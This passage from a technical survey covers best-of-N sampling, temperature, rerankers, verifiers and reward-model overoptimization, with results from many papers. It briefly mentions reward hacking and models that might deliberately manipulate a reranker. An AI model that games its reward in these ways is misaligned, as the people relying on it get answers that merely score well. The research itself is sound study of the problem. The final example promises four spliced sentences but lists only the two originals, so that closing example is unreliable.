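If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 78%, 20% and 2%. A temperature of 2 gives 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature approaches 0, the model always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

Long outputs are vulnerable to very unlikely tokens. If each step has a 1% chance of producing a token that ruins the answer, only 13% of 200-token answers escape. Two common methods remove such tokens before each draw and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1:

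- Nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen level, such as 90%.
- Epsilon sampling keeps every token with a probability of at least ε, such as 2%.

If one token has a probability of 92% and another has 5%, nucleus sampling at 90% keeps only the first, while epsilon sampling at 2% keeps both. If the distribution is flat, with 200 tokens at 0.5% each, nucleus sampling keeps 180 of them. Epsilon sampling removes them all, so the program has to fall back on the most probable token.

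*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 1 and no cut-off, using models from 2024 or earlier. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Benchmark | Greedy decoding | Average single sample |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 31.8 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 67.6 | 64.4 |
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | 47.8 | 50.7 |
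| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended instructions) | 26.8 | 29.2 |

The loss in programming cancels the benefit of a small pool. At an average success rate of 31.8%, two samples can cover at most 53.5% of the problems, and less if some problems are harder than others. Even with a perfect checker, it therefore takes at least three samples to beat one greedy answer. Adding the greedy answer to the pool avoids most of this risk and requires one extra candidate.

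At temperature 1.5, the same model did poorly on maths and programming but still did fairly well on open-ended instructions. The best temperature thus depends on how much a single odd token damages the answer. A repetition penalty, another common way to vary the output, can also hurt maths answers, because it discourages tokens that have already appeared and these answers need to repeat the numbers in the question. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct did best with a setting that slightly encouraged repetition.

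Training on human preferences may also narrow the pool of candidates. Song and colleagues tested versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), and on several benchmarks the scores varied less between sampling runs. They suggest the outputs had become less diverse. This evidence is indirect, because scores also vary less when a model gets nearly every question right.

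### How coverage grows with repeated sampling

Early studies of repeated sampling found very high coverage from weak models. Song and colleagues cite a 2024 result in which Llama-2-7B solved 97.7% of GSM8K questions when the best of 256 answers counted. Such figures should be compared with random guessing, which reaches 99% coverage with 16 samples on questions with four options. Free-form numerical answers, like those in GSM8K, are harder to guess.

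Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, measured both coverage and the accuracy of a learned verifier on the MATH benchmark, with the small model Gemma 2B. Coverage rose steadily with N, as in *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study by Brown and colleagues that they cite. They fitted it with the curve

pool coverage ≈ e^(a × N^b)

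where a and b depend on the temperature. Both are negative when coverage rises towards 100%. The model's accuracy was about 22% with one sample, and its coverage was 60% with 32. A curve through these two points has a = −1.51 and b = −0.31, and it predicts 66% at N = 64 and 84% at N = 1,000. As in Iyengar's MATH data, coverage grows slowly because the model almost never solves some of the problems.

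With 32 samples to choose from, the verifier's accuracy was 26.8%, about 5 points above that of a single sample. Coverage rose by 38 points, so the verifier achieved about an eighth of the possible improvement.

Higher temperatures widened this gap. For oracle selection, the best temperature rose with N, because a large pool benefits from more varied attempts. The verifier generally did better at lower temperatures. Its accuracy improved with N at very low temperatures, but at higher ones it eventually fell as N grew, and the decline was faster at higher temperatures. Chow and colleagues think that high temperatures produce more bad samples, some of which the verifier mistakes for good ones. A developer who tunes the temperature by coverage alone may therefore choose a setting that makes the returned answers worse.

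They also looked for the best temperature and N for each problem. Low temperatures worked well on easy problems with almost any N, while harder problems needed a high temperature and many samples. These settings partly reflect lucky runs, because each was chosen as the best of many combinations after the results were known.

### Varying the prompt, the model or the input

More samples from the same model don't help much with questions that it never gets right. Adding a second model can change which questions those are, and so can a different prompt, such as one that gives other worked examples or asks for another method of solution. Suppose each of two models solves half of the questions 20% of the time and never solves the other half. Mixing them brings no gain if they fail on the same half. If they fail on opposite halves, ten samples from each will include at least one correct answer for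 89% of all questions on average, compared with 49% for 20 samples from one model.

A developer can also process the input in different ways. Ugan, Züfle and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following*, did this in the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's entry for IWSLT 2026, an annual evaluation of speech translation systems. Their system receives a recording up to 15 minutes long and an instruction to transcribe it, translate it, summarise it or answer a question about it. A fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Omni, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes audio directly, produces 17 candidates:

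- one by greedy decoding from the whole recording;
- one by greedy decoding after a program has cut the recording into short segments;
- 15 samples from the whole recording at temperature 0.8.

The system gets no task label, so the same reranker has to work for every task. The table gives the change from the greedy output. Word error rate counts the wrong, missing and added words per 100 words of the correct transcript, so a negative change is an improvement. The other columns use BERTScore for answers and summaries and COMET for translations, where a positive change is an improvement.

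| Selection method | Transcription (word error rate) | Question answering | Summarisation | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle selection | −32.1 | +14.4 | +3.9 | +6.1 |
| Likelihood | −24.9 | −11.1 | −8.6 | +0.9 |
| MBR | +3.1 | +0.2 | −0.8 | +0.3 |
| Likelihood and MBR combined | −19.3 | −3.3 | −2.2 | +1.1 |
| One prompt listing all candidates | +4.2 | −4.3 | −2.0 | −1.4 |
| Pairwise comparisons in sequence | −5.6 | −3.8 | −1.7 | −1.0 |

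(The paper's text gives the oracle gain in translation as 2.0 points, but its tables give 6.1, both overall and as the average of the separate languages.)

No reranker captured the gains on every task. Likelihood selection, which returns the candidate that the original Qwen2.5-Omni gives the highest probability, worked well for transcription. But it chose the candidate produced by processing the audio in segments for 23% of the questions and 35% of the summaries, even though both tasks need information from the whole recording. In a separate test, segmenting the audio cut the word error rate from 37.7 to 11.7 and raised the translation score from 73.9 to 80.6, but lowered the question-answering score from 40.4 to −11.1.

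MBR avoided this problem because the segmented output differed from the other 16, but that difference also kept MBR from ever choosing it when it was the best. If likelihood and MBR select the same output, the combined method returns it. Otherwise, it asks the model to compare the two choices. The combined method had the best average result but did worse than greedy decoding on questions and summaries.

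In the pairwise method, the model tended to choose whichever candidate came first. The method compares the greedy output with another candidate, then compares the winner with the next candidate, and so on. The model wrongly chose the first candidate an average of 35 percentage points more often than it wrongly chose the second. A round-robin tournament, which compares every pair, reduced this difference to 3 points. It still did worse than greedy decoding on three of the four tasks, so candidate order was only part of the problem.

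The oracle results probably overstate how much selecting from the pool could improve the answers. An oracle that picks the highest BERTScore among 17 answers also benefits from BERTScore's errors, so part of the 14.4-point gain may not be a real improvement. Word error rate is more exact, but its large gain reflects a poor starting point of 40.8. A better generator improved transcription more than perfect selection did. Ugan and colleagues also built a system that first transcribed the audio with a dedicated speech recogniser, and its single output had a word error rate of 5.9, while oracle selection from the pool of 17 only reached 8.7.

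They used the combined reranker only for English and Chinese, since it gave no reliable benefit in German or Italian. In English, it lowered the word error rate from 37.7 to 21.4, but the answers and summaries were slightly worse. They chose the languages on the same test set they used to report these gains, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

### Stopping when the best score settles

A fixed N wastes work on inputs where a good candidate appears early. Chen and colleagues propose QUIT, a stopping rule for translation that generates candidates in small batches:

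1. Generate eight candidates and add them to the pool.
2. Run the reranker on the pool and record the best score so far.
3. After every eight batches, find the difference between the highest and lowest of the last eight recorded scores.
4. If the difference is at most 0.001, return the current choice. Otherwise continue, up to 512 candidates.

They tested it with three translation models on 19 language pairs. Compared with generating all 512 candidates, it made the whole process 3.4 to 4.1 times faster with QE selection and 1.5 to 2.7 times faster with MBR. Earlier methods that only reduce the number of MBR comparisons gained 5% at most. Generating the 512 candidates took 53.5 seconds per text segment on average, while MBR selection took 1.4 seconds.

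Most of the saving with QE would occur even if all sentences were equally difficult. When scores come in random order, the best of the first 64 candidates has a one in eight chance of being among the first eight, in which case the rule stops at 64. The best of the first 128 has a nine in 16 chance of being among the first 72, in which case the rule would stop at 128. Continuing this calculation gives an average of about 153 candidates, or 3.3 times fewer than 512. A smaller fixed pool might therefore save nearly as much, but the main experiments compare QUIT only with the full 512 and with faster versions of MBR.

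Chen and colleagues also tested whether changes in the best score identify the sentences where stopping early would affect quality. The signal was better than chance but weak, scoring about 0.36 for MBR and 0.16 for QE on a scale where 0 is random ranking and 1 is perfect.

They scored the translations with the selecting metric and held-out scorers, but used no human ratings. Most scores stayed very close to those of the full pool. But for QE selection, some held-out scores were better with early stopping. The table shows this for Hy-MT2, a 30-billion-parameter translation model, on the WMT24 test set. CometKiwi is the selecting metric, ChrF++ measures overlap with a human translation, and GEMBA is a language model that marks errors. Higher is better for all three.

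| Batches between checks | Speedup | CometKiwi | ChrF++ | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.2 | 0.829 | 48.8 | −2.03 |
| 8 | 4.1 | 0.832 | 48.5 | −2.06 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 0.834 | 48.2 | −2.16 |
| No early stopping | 1.0 | 0.837 | 47.7 | −2.37 |

As the pool grew, CometKiwi rose while the other two scores fell, as reranker overfitting would cause. But with Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model that translated less well, the full pool scored better than the earliest stopping on GEMBA and two other neural metrics, though ChrF++ again fell. A weaker translator may gain more from a large pool before the reranker's errors outweigh the benefit.

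### Sharing a budget between prompts

*ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) keeps the total number of samples fixed and gives more of them to the prompts that can benefit most. Its example has two prompts, with success rates of 95% and 5%, and 50 samples to divide between them. An equal split solves 1.72 of the two prompts on average. Drawing ten samples for each and then giving the other 30 to whichever prompt has no success yet raises the average to 1.87, because the easy prompt almost never needs more than ten.

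For reward models, which give a range of scores, the procedure has two stages. In the main experiments, the budget was 120 samples per prompt for batches of five prompts:

1. Draw 90 samples for each prompt and score them.
2. Estimate the distribution of scores for each prompt by placing a small bell curve around every observed score and adding the curves together.
3. Use these estimates to calculate how much each extra sample would raise the expected best score for its prompt.
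4. Assign the remaining 150 samples one at a time, always to the prompt with the largest expected increase.
5. Generate those samples and return the highest-scoring response for each prompt.

Assigning samples one at a time gives the best split for the estimated distributions because each extra sample for a prompt adds less than the one before. The model can generate all samples within a stage in parallel, so the method adds only one pause.

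Raman and colleagues tested 12 combinations of language model and reward model on 50 batches of prompts each. They measured how often the adaptive split achieved a higher total reward than an equal split of the same budget. For a typical batch, the adaptive split won 54% to 62% of the time, depending on the models, where 50% would mean no advantage. It also remained competitive with equal splits that used 20% more samples. Its advantage grew with batch size, because larger batches offer more chances to move samples to the prompts where they help.

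The same reward model selected the responses and measured these gains, so the gains show that the method finds high scores more efficiently, but not whether the responses are better. The method gives extra samples to the prompts where the best score is predicted to rise most. Some of those prompts may look promising because good responses are still to be found, and others because the reward model makes large errors on them. In the second case, the method would concentrate sampling where overfitting is most likely.

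### Training the generator for selection

Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model for making each single answer as good as possible, which can reduce the variety that best-of-N needs. Chow and colleagues instead train the model to improve the answer that the system returns after selection. With a perfect checker, this means maximising coverage. For a problem with success rate p, a small increase in p raises coverage by that increase multiplied by

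N × (1 − p)^(N−1)

With N = 32, the multiplier is 23 for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, 1.2 at 10% and practically zero at 50%. Ordinary training for accuracy uses a multiplier of 1 for every problem. Training for selection therefore concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves and gives almost no weight to raising a 50% success rate.

A learned verifier makes mistakes, so it needs a different procedure. In each training step:

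1. The model writes a pool of answers and the verifier selects one.
2. The training program checks the selected answer against the known solution.
3. If the answer is correct, the update makes it more likely and makes answers that the verifier would rank above it less likely.
4. If the answer is wrong, the update does the reverse.

The verifier itself doesn't change. Over many steps, the generator learns to write fewer of the wrong answers that this verifier prefers.

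Chow and colleagues judged the results by correct final answers in maths and by test cases in programming, rather than by the verifier's scores. On MATH, training Gemma 2B with pools of 32 candidates raised the accuracy of its verifier-selected answers from 26.8% to 30.8%. Single-sample accuracy rose by about the same amount, from 22% to 26%, so these figures are stronger evidence that the generator improved than that selection became more beneficial. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the verifier's scores did poorly, which Chow and colleagues attribute to reward hacking.

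Training with a perfect checker increased coverage at N = 32 from 60% to 67%. On programming tasks, a version that learned only from correct answers raised coverage at N = 16 from 61.6% to 67.1%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%. Coverage also rose on two maths benchmarks not used in training.

The two aims were only partly compatible. The model trained with the learned verifier showed no significant gain in coverage. Models trained with the perfect checker improved verifier-selected accuracy by much less than the model trained with the verifier. A generator tuned this way may therefore need retraining when the developer replaces the reranker.

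## Experiments that raise N where true quality is known

Most studies that measure true quality as N grows use questions with a checkable answer. Others use a large "gold" reward model instead of human judges, because it can score thousands of responses to the same prompt at little cost.

### Verifiers for school mathematics

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues tested how long enlarging the pool keeps helping on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They used a generator and a verifier from the GPT-3 family, each with 6 billion parameters. Accuracy improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then started to fall. They concluded that the risk of finding wrong solutions that fool the verifier eventually outweighs the benefits of more searching.

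Below that point, selection worked very well. With 100 solutions per problem, the 6-billion-parameter system slightly outperformed single answers from a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Cobbe and colleagues used 100 solutions in most of their tests because this gave most of the improvement with a modest amount of computation.

They improved the results further by taking a majority vote among the solutions that the verifier ranked highest. Voting worked best among the top 3 to 5 of 100 solutions, and among about the top 30 of 3,200. With voting, a single wrong solution that the verifier ranks highly can't decide the answer unless other top-ranked solutions reach the same wrong answer.

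The verifier probably didn't check the reasoning closely. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and Cobbe and colleagues suggest that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse cues. Verifiers trained to judge only complete solutions soon overfitted their training data, while those trained to predict correctness after every token were still improving late in training.

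### Gold reward models

Human ratings for pools of thousands of responses would be very expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by choosing a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold model and defining its score as true quality. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate it:

1. A GPT-3 model wrote pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions.
2. The gold model scored both responses in each pair, and the researchers labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred.
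3. They trained rerankers with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons.
4. They ran best-of-N with each reranker and recorded the gold scores of the selected responses.

The gold score first rose with N and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted it with the curve

gold reward = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between best-of-N and the original model, and the average single sample has a gold reward of 0. They calculated the divergence with the usual formula, log N − (N−1)/N. The coefficient α determines how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β determines how soon it turns down. The curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β).

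If α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, in units where gold scores have a standard deviation of 1, the gold reward peaks at 0.80 when d = 2, or an N of about 147. It then declines slowly, to 0.76 at N = 1,000 and 0.53 at N = 60,000. Halving β to 0.1 doubles the peak to 1.6 and moves it to d = 4, or an N of about 24 million. The best N is this sensitive to β because d grows only with the square root of log N.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from results up to N = 1,000, then tested whether it predicted results from pools of up to 60,000 responses.

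Larger rerankers did better. Both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reranker's size, and β fell as the reranker grew. More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overfitting. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, rerankers of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones didn't help.

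The researchers also found weak evidence that two rerankers with the same error on unseen comparisons resist overfitting equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data. If this holds, developers could judge a reranker without running large pools. But the decoy model shows that average error on ordinary pairs can hide errors at the top of the score range, so developers would still need to check that the finding holds for their own reranker.

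A larger generator did not make overfitting worse, though only two sizes were compared, which is too few to establish a trend. The generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than the one with 1.2 billion, because its single responses were already better. The KL divergence at which the gold score peaked was almost the same for both, as was the difference between the reranker's score and the gold score.

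Gao and colleagues attribute α and β to different kinds of error. Independent noise, like that in the bell-curve model, makes the gold score rise more slowly than the reranker's score but never makes it fall. They think the fall comes mostly from responses unlike those the reranker was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reranker would keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

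### What a gold model cannot show

Scores from a gold model measure how well the reranker imitates the gold model, so they can't reveal the gold model's own errors about what people want. If the gold model gives higher scores to confident but false answers, for instance, a reranker that does the same appears to be improving. Gao and colleagues name this second source of overoptimization as the main limitation of their work.

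The setting may also be easier than real use. The gold model and the rerankers shared the GPT-3 architecture, so they may have made similar errors, and the preference labels were perfectly consistent, unlike those of human raters. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves could fail to hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reranker, which theirs could not do. The general shape of the curve is therefore more useful than the exact N at which it peaks.

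A newer study, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and rerankers with 0.6 to 4 billion. It relates performance to both the number of training comparisons, M, and the KL divergence, K:

performance is roughly proportional to √(the smaller of log M and K)

For best-of-N, K grows roughly as log N. Performance therefore rises until K reaches log M, after which only more comparisons can raise it. Raising it this way takes a lot of data, since going from 1,000 to 1 million comparisons increases √(log M) by only 41%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments, and the fit remained good with noise and with rerankers of different sizes. Unlike the 2022 curve, the formula does not include a decline. It estimates the performance the training data can support, so it is less useful for predicting the harm from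 too large a pool.

### Checkers that pass wrong answers

A program that checks answers can seem safer than a reward model, because it gives no extra credit for style or length. But if it sometimes accepts wrong answers, its errors limit what more samples can achieve. Suppose a system draws programs until one passes a set of tests. If a fraction p of all samples are correct and pass, and a fraction f are wrong but also pass, then

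chance that the first passing program is correct = p / (p + f)

With p at 10% and f at 5%, this is 67%. The formula doesn't include the number of samples, so drawing more makes it more likely that some program passes, but doesn't make a passing program more likely to be correct.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this argument and tested it on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks with incomplete tests. Models with lower single-sample accuracy produced more false positives, meaning wrong programs that pass the tests. A weak model with unlimited attempts therefore can't match the single-attempt accuracy of a strong enough model. False positives may have other faults, such as poor coding style.

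When a wrong program does more harm than no program, extra attempts can reduce the overall benefit. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below 10. A simple example with two equally common kinds of problem shows why:

- On easy problems, 80% of samples are correct and 2% are false positives.
- On hard problems, 1% are correct and 4% are false positives.

If a correct program scores +1, a wrong one −1 and no program 0, the average score per problem is 0.38 with one attempt and 0.43 with two. By the third attempt, the system has solved most of the easy problems, and the programs that still pass are mostly wrong answers to hard ones. With unlimited attempts, the average score falls to 0.18, even though the share of problems solved rises from 41% to 59%.

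Accuracy levels off here rather than falling, because a pass/fail checker gives all passing programs the same score. A reranker with graded scores can do worse, since it may score false positives above correct answers. When it does, a larger pool makes a wrong choice more likely, as in the decoy model.

Maths benchmarks have a similar problem, since a solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marking of final answers with manual marking of the solutions. Accuracy was lower under manual marking at every value of N. False positives were more common on harder benchmarks, and general-purpose models produced more of them than models specialised in maths. Final-answer accuracy is therefore a fair way to compare selection methods, but it probably overstates how many selected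 solutions are sound.

### Ensembles of reward models

If a reranker's errors come partly from chance, one remedy is to train several and combine their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues describe three ways of doing this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023):

- The mean rule takes the average score.
- The worst-case rule takes the lowest score.
- The uncertainty-weighted rule takes the average score and subtracts λ times the variance of the scores.

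Suppose three reward models give candidate A scores of 2, 2 and 8, and candidate B scores of 3, 3 and 3. The mean rule selects A, with an average of 4, even though the score of 8 may be a mistake. The worst-case rule selects B, because A's lowest score is 2. The uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 0.5 also selects B, because the variance of A's scores is 8, which lowers A's result to 4 − 0.5 × 8 = 0. The worst-case rule protects against overestimates as long as at least one reward model doesn't overrate the candidate.

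The same caution can make the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reject the best candidate. If A's scores are 8, 8 and 2 and the 2 is the mistake, both rules still select B. An ensemble also multiplies the compute needed for training and scoring, and the extra compute is mostly wasted if a single reward model is already accurate. An ensemble can handle text of any length because it doesn't need to match answers.

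Ensembles work less well when their members make the same mistakes. If each of k members has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With five members and independent errors, the variance falls to 20% of its original value. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, it falls only to 68%, and adding more members cannot bring it below 60%.

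Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied this problem in both training and reranking. Optimising for one reward model often failed to raise the score from another trained on the same data, so the models' errors differed and an ensemble could cancel some of them. They compared ensembles whose members shared one pretrained language model and differed only in the fine-tuning seed with ensembles whose members also had different pretraining seeds. The second kind generalised better, and both kinds outperformed single reward models. But several kinds of reward hacking remained because all members of the ensemble had similar error patterns, and taking the lowest score doesn't help when every member overrates the same response.

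Pretraining several language models takes a great deal of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ensembles that need less, because their members share most of their network and differ only in the final layer or in a small set of added weights (LoRA). One comparison found the LoRA version more effective against reward hacking. Another method averages the weights of several reward models, so only one model has to run during selection. Under the formula above, these savings probably have a limit, since the more the members share, the more their errors are likely to correlate.

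### Regularised best-of-N

A second reward model isn't the only protection against a single inflated score. Jinnai and colleagues (2024) and Ichihara and colleagues (2025) proposed regularised versions of best-of-N, which also consider how typical a candidate is of the generator's output. Yu, Wu and Block describe the 2024 method in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). It converts each response to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and penalises distance from the generator's usual output. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. When one candidate is compared with the whole pool, this is simply its average distance to the pool's members, so the rule can be written as

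score(y) = r(y) − β × (average distance from y to the candidates in the pool)

This combines a reward model with MBR decoding. If a strange response scores 9 with an average distance of 0.8, and a typical one scores 8 with an average distance of 0.3, the system chooses the typical response whenever β is above 2.

The method addresses errors on unusual text, but it doesn't correct a reranker that overrates a fault most of the pool shares, such as needless length. When the reranker is accurate, the penalty can rule out an excellent response because it differs from the rest. The candidates don't have to be short or match each other exactly.

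According to Yu and colleagues, the method improved on ordinary best-of-N as N grew, but the computation it requires rises with the square of N, which they consider impractical even for moderate pools. If the distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings, the program can produce the same rankings by averaging the normalised embeddings once and comparing each candidate with that average. The number of comparisons is then proportional to N.

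### Caution about unfamiliar responses

Yu and colleagues try to detect directly whether a response is unfamiliar to the reward model. Their method, called caution, adapts a technique that reinforcement learning uses to reward exploration of new situations, but turns the reward into a penalty:

1. The generator writes ordinary responses to a set of training prompts.
2. The reward model processes these responses, and the program records its internal activations at one layer.
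3. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce these activations from the same responses.
4. For each new candidate, the program measures the predictor's error and subtracts a multiple of it from the reward model's score.

The predictor should be accurate on familiar text and inaccurate on text unlike its training examples. λ controls the size of the penalty. In the tests, it was a mixing weight between the reward model and the penalty, so at λ = 1 only the penalty counted.

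Yu and colleagues generated up to 512 responses per question with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and scored them with the OASST reward model. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K prompts and also tested it on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. The table shows the accuracy of the selected answers, first at the best N and then at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
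|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model and caution | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Caution only | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline and raised the peak. On the other two benchmarks, caution worked better without the reward model, so the reward model was doing harm. These results support penalising unfamiliar responses when the reranker is weak, but they don't show how much the penalty hurts performance when the reranker is strong.

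Part of the gain probably comes from formatting. The instructions required the final answer in a particular format, and the reward model often gave higher scores to long responses that didn't use it. Yu and colleagues note that most responses to easier problems contained the right answer but not always in the required format, and that caution at least filtered out the badly formatted ones. Accuracy of 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, where many questions are multiple choice, is far below what guessing would achieve, which suggests that many selected responses failed for reasons other than faulty reasoning. A simple format check might have produced some of the same gain.

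The method worked better when the predictor learned to reproduce the reward model's own activations. Accuracy at N = 512 was 81.0% for caution, compared with 74.9% when the predictor instead learned to reproduce a randomly initialised network (at λ = 0.8). Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's activations more closely but were worse at detecting unfamiliar responses, apparently because they also learned to reproduce the activations for those responses.

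On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues also compared caution with soft best-of-n, best-of-Poisson and a selection rule that uses the same chi-squared penalty as the pessimistic algorithm. Performance declined least with caution, and combining it with any of the other methods did not make it more stable.

Caution roughly doubles the computation needed for scoring, and the developer has to train the predictor and choose λ. On GSM8K, λ values from 0.6 to 0.8 worked well. With a good reranker, a lower value would be safer, because the penalty also applies to unusual responses that deserve their high scores. The method can score text of any length without matching answers, but the tests cover only tasks with checkable answers.

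### Majority of the Bests

Best-of-N can also fail through bad luck in a particular pool. For one maths question, it returned the right answer less than 80% of the time even with large pools, although the generator alone was right only 30% of the time. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, use this example to argue that a system should return the answer that best-of-N would select most often. Repeating the whole process many times would be expensive, so they reuse a single pool:

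1. Generate and score N candidates.
2. Draw m of them at random, allowing repeats, and record the final answer of the highest-scoring one.
3. Repeat the draw about 10,000 times.
4. Return the answer recorded most often.

The repeated draws need no further calls to the language model or the reranker. They amount to a vote in which higher-ranked candidates have more weight. The candidate with the i-th highest score wins a draw with probability

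((N − i + 1)^m − (N − i)^m) / N^m

With N = 10 and m = 3, the top four candidates have weights of about 27%, 22%, 17% and 13%. If the top candidate is wrong but the second and fourth agree on the right answer, the right answer gets at least 34% of the vote and beats the top candidate.

When m is too large, the top candidate wins most draws. At m = N, it appears in at least 63% of the draws and wins each of those, so the method gives the same result as best-of-N. Rakhsha and colleagues either set m to the square root of N or chose the m at which the distribution of winners changed least from one size to the next. Both choices came close to the best m in their tests.

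The method did better than best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of generator, reward model and benchmark. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B with 128 candidates and GRM, a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Weighted best-of-N adds up the scores of all candidates that share an answer. The last column uses the version of the method that chooses m automatically.

| Benchmark | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Weighted best-of-N | Majority of the Bests |
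|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 64.0 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 70.0 |
| MMLU-Pro maths | 66.1 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 69.3 |
| MMLU-Pro chemistry | 49.0 | 52.5 | 53.1 | 56.5 |
| GSM8K | 81.0 | 80.4 | 81.3 | 82.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.7 | 76.2 | 54.9 | 77.4 |

The new method's largest improvement over best-of-N on MATH500 was 11.4 points, for Llama-3.1-8B with the ArmoRM reward model. But majority vote gained 9.1 of those points without a reranker, and weighted best-of-N did as well as the new method. The advantage over the best of the three older methods is therefore a more realistic measure, and it is at most 3.4 points in the table.

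In the decoy model, the method delays overfitting but doesn't prevent it. If all correct outputs share one answer and all decoys share another, correct outputs win more draws than decoys as long as m is at most 68. With m equal to the square root of N, the method therefore usually succeeds up to an N of about 4,700. In larger pools, decoys win most of the draws and the vote selects the wrong answer. Ordinary best-of-N, by comparison, performs best at N = 23.

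The method loses accuracy on hard questions when the reranker is good. If one of 128 candidates is correct and the reranker is perfect, best-of-N always finds it. With m = 11, the correct candidate appears in only about 8% of the draws, so it loses to any wrong answer that wins more draws. In Rakhsha and colleagues' data, too, reducing the sample from N to m did the most harm when the reranker was accurate and the generator was weak. The method also requires final answers that a program can match, so it doesn't apply to essays or summaries.

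### Radial Consensus Score

The remaining method uses agreement among responses instead of a reward model. Ordinary majority voting fails when correct answers are worded differently. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) includes an example where six of ten responses to a physics question gave the correct formula, γB, but in different notation or followed by extra words. Exact matching counted all ten responses as different answers, so the tie had to be broken arbitrarily.

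Radial Consensus Score extracts the final answer from each response, converts it to an embedding of length 1 and averages the embeddings to find a centre. It then returns the answer closest to that centre. The basic version weights all answers equally. Another version gives more weight to responses to which the generator assigned a higher probability, which requires access to those probabilities.

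For embeddings of length 1, the answer closest to the centre is also the one with the highest average cosine similarity to the pool. The basic version is therefore MBR decoding with cosine similarity, but it needs N comparisons instead of the roughly N² of a direct calculation. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the equivalence and present using final answers instead of full solutions as their contribution. Accuracy fell when they used the full reasoning, because shared wording made the candidates look too similar.

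The experiments used five open models with pools of 5 to 40 responses. The basic version did significantly better than majority vote in 15 of the 25 combinations of model and benchmark. The table shows average accuracy over the five benchmarks with 10 responses per question.

| Selection method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, one response | 53.8 | 58.3 |
| Majority vote | 51.6 | 53.6 |
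| Radial Consensus Score, equal weights | 57.0 | 56.7 |
| Radial Consensus Score, probability weights | 55.9 | 60.2 |
| Oracle selection | 79.6 | 79.2 |

The improvement over majority vote is partly due to poor candidates. The researchers sampled at temperature 1 and kept empty or broken responses, which is why majority vote did worse than a single greedy response. With Llama-3.2-3B, the basic version of the new method also did worse than the greedy response. On two benchmarks, the researchers judged correctness by word overlap with a reference answer, which is less reliable than an exact check, but the results held when they varied the required overlap.

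The method has no learned quality score, so it can't select a response for exploiting a reward model. It can still select a common mistake, because it relies on correct answers clustering together. If the answers form one correct and one incorrect cluster, the equal-weight version is reliable only when more than half of the pool is correct. A larger pool then makes the majority clearer, even if the majority is wrong.

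The tests don't compare agreement with a trained reward model, so they can't show when agreement is the better choice. A developer who already has a good reranker could lose a lot of accuracy by relying on agreement alone, because an accurate reranker can find a single correct answer among many wrong ones. Radial Consensus Score doesn't need exact matches, but it needs a short final answer that a program can extract. Its advantage over majority vote mostly disappears when answers are numbers or multiple-choice options and the pool is large.

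## Experiments that splice parts of different candidates

Suppose a pool contains "Curie won the 1903 prize in physics" and "Curie won the 1911 prize in chemistry". Both sentences are true, and both contain the words "prize in". If a program merges them at those words, either year can lead to either field, so the result contains four sentences:

- Curie won the 1903 prize in physics.
- Curie won the 1911 prize in chemistry.
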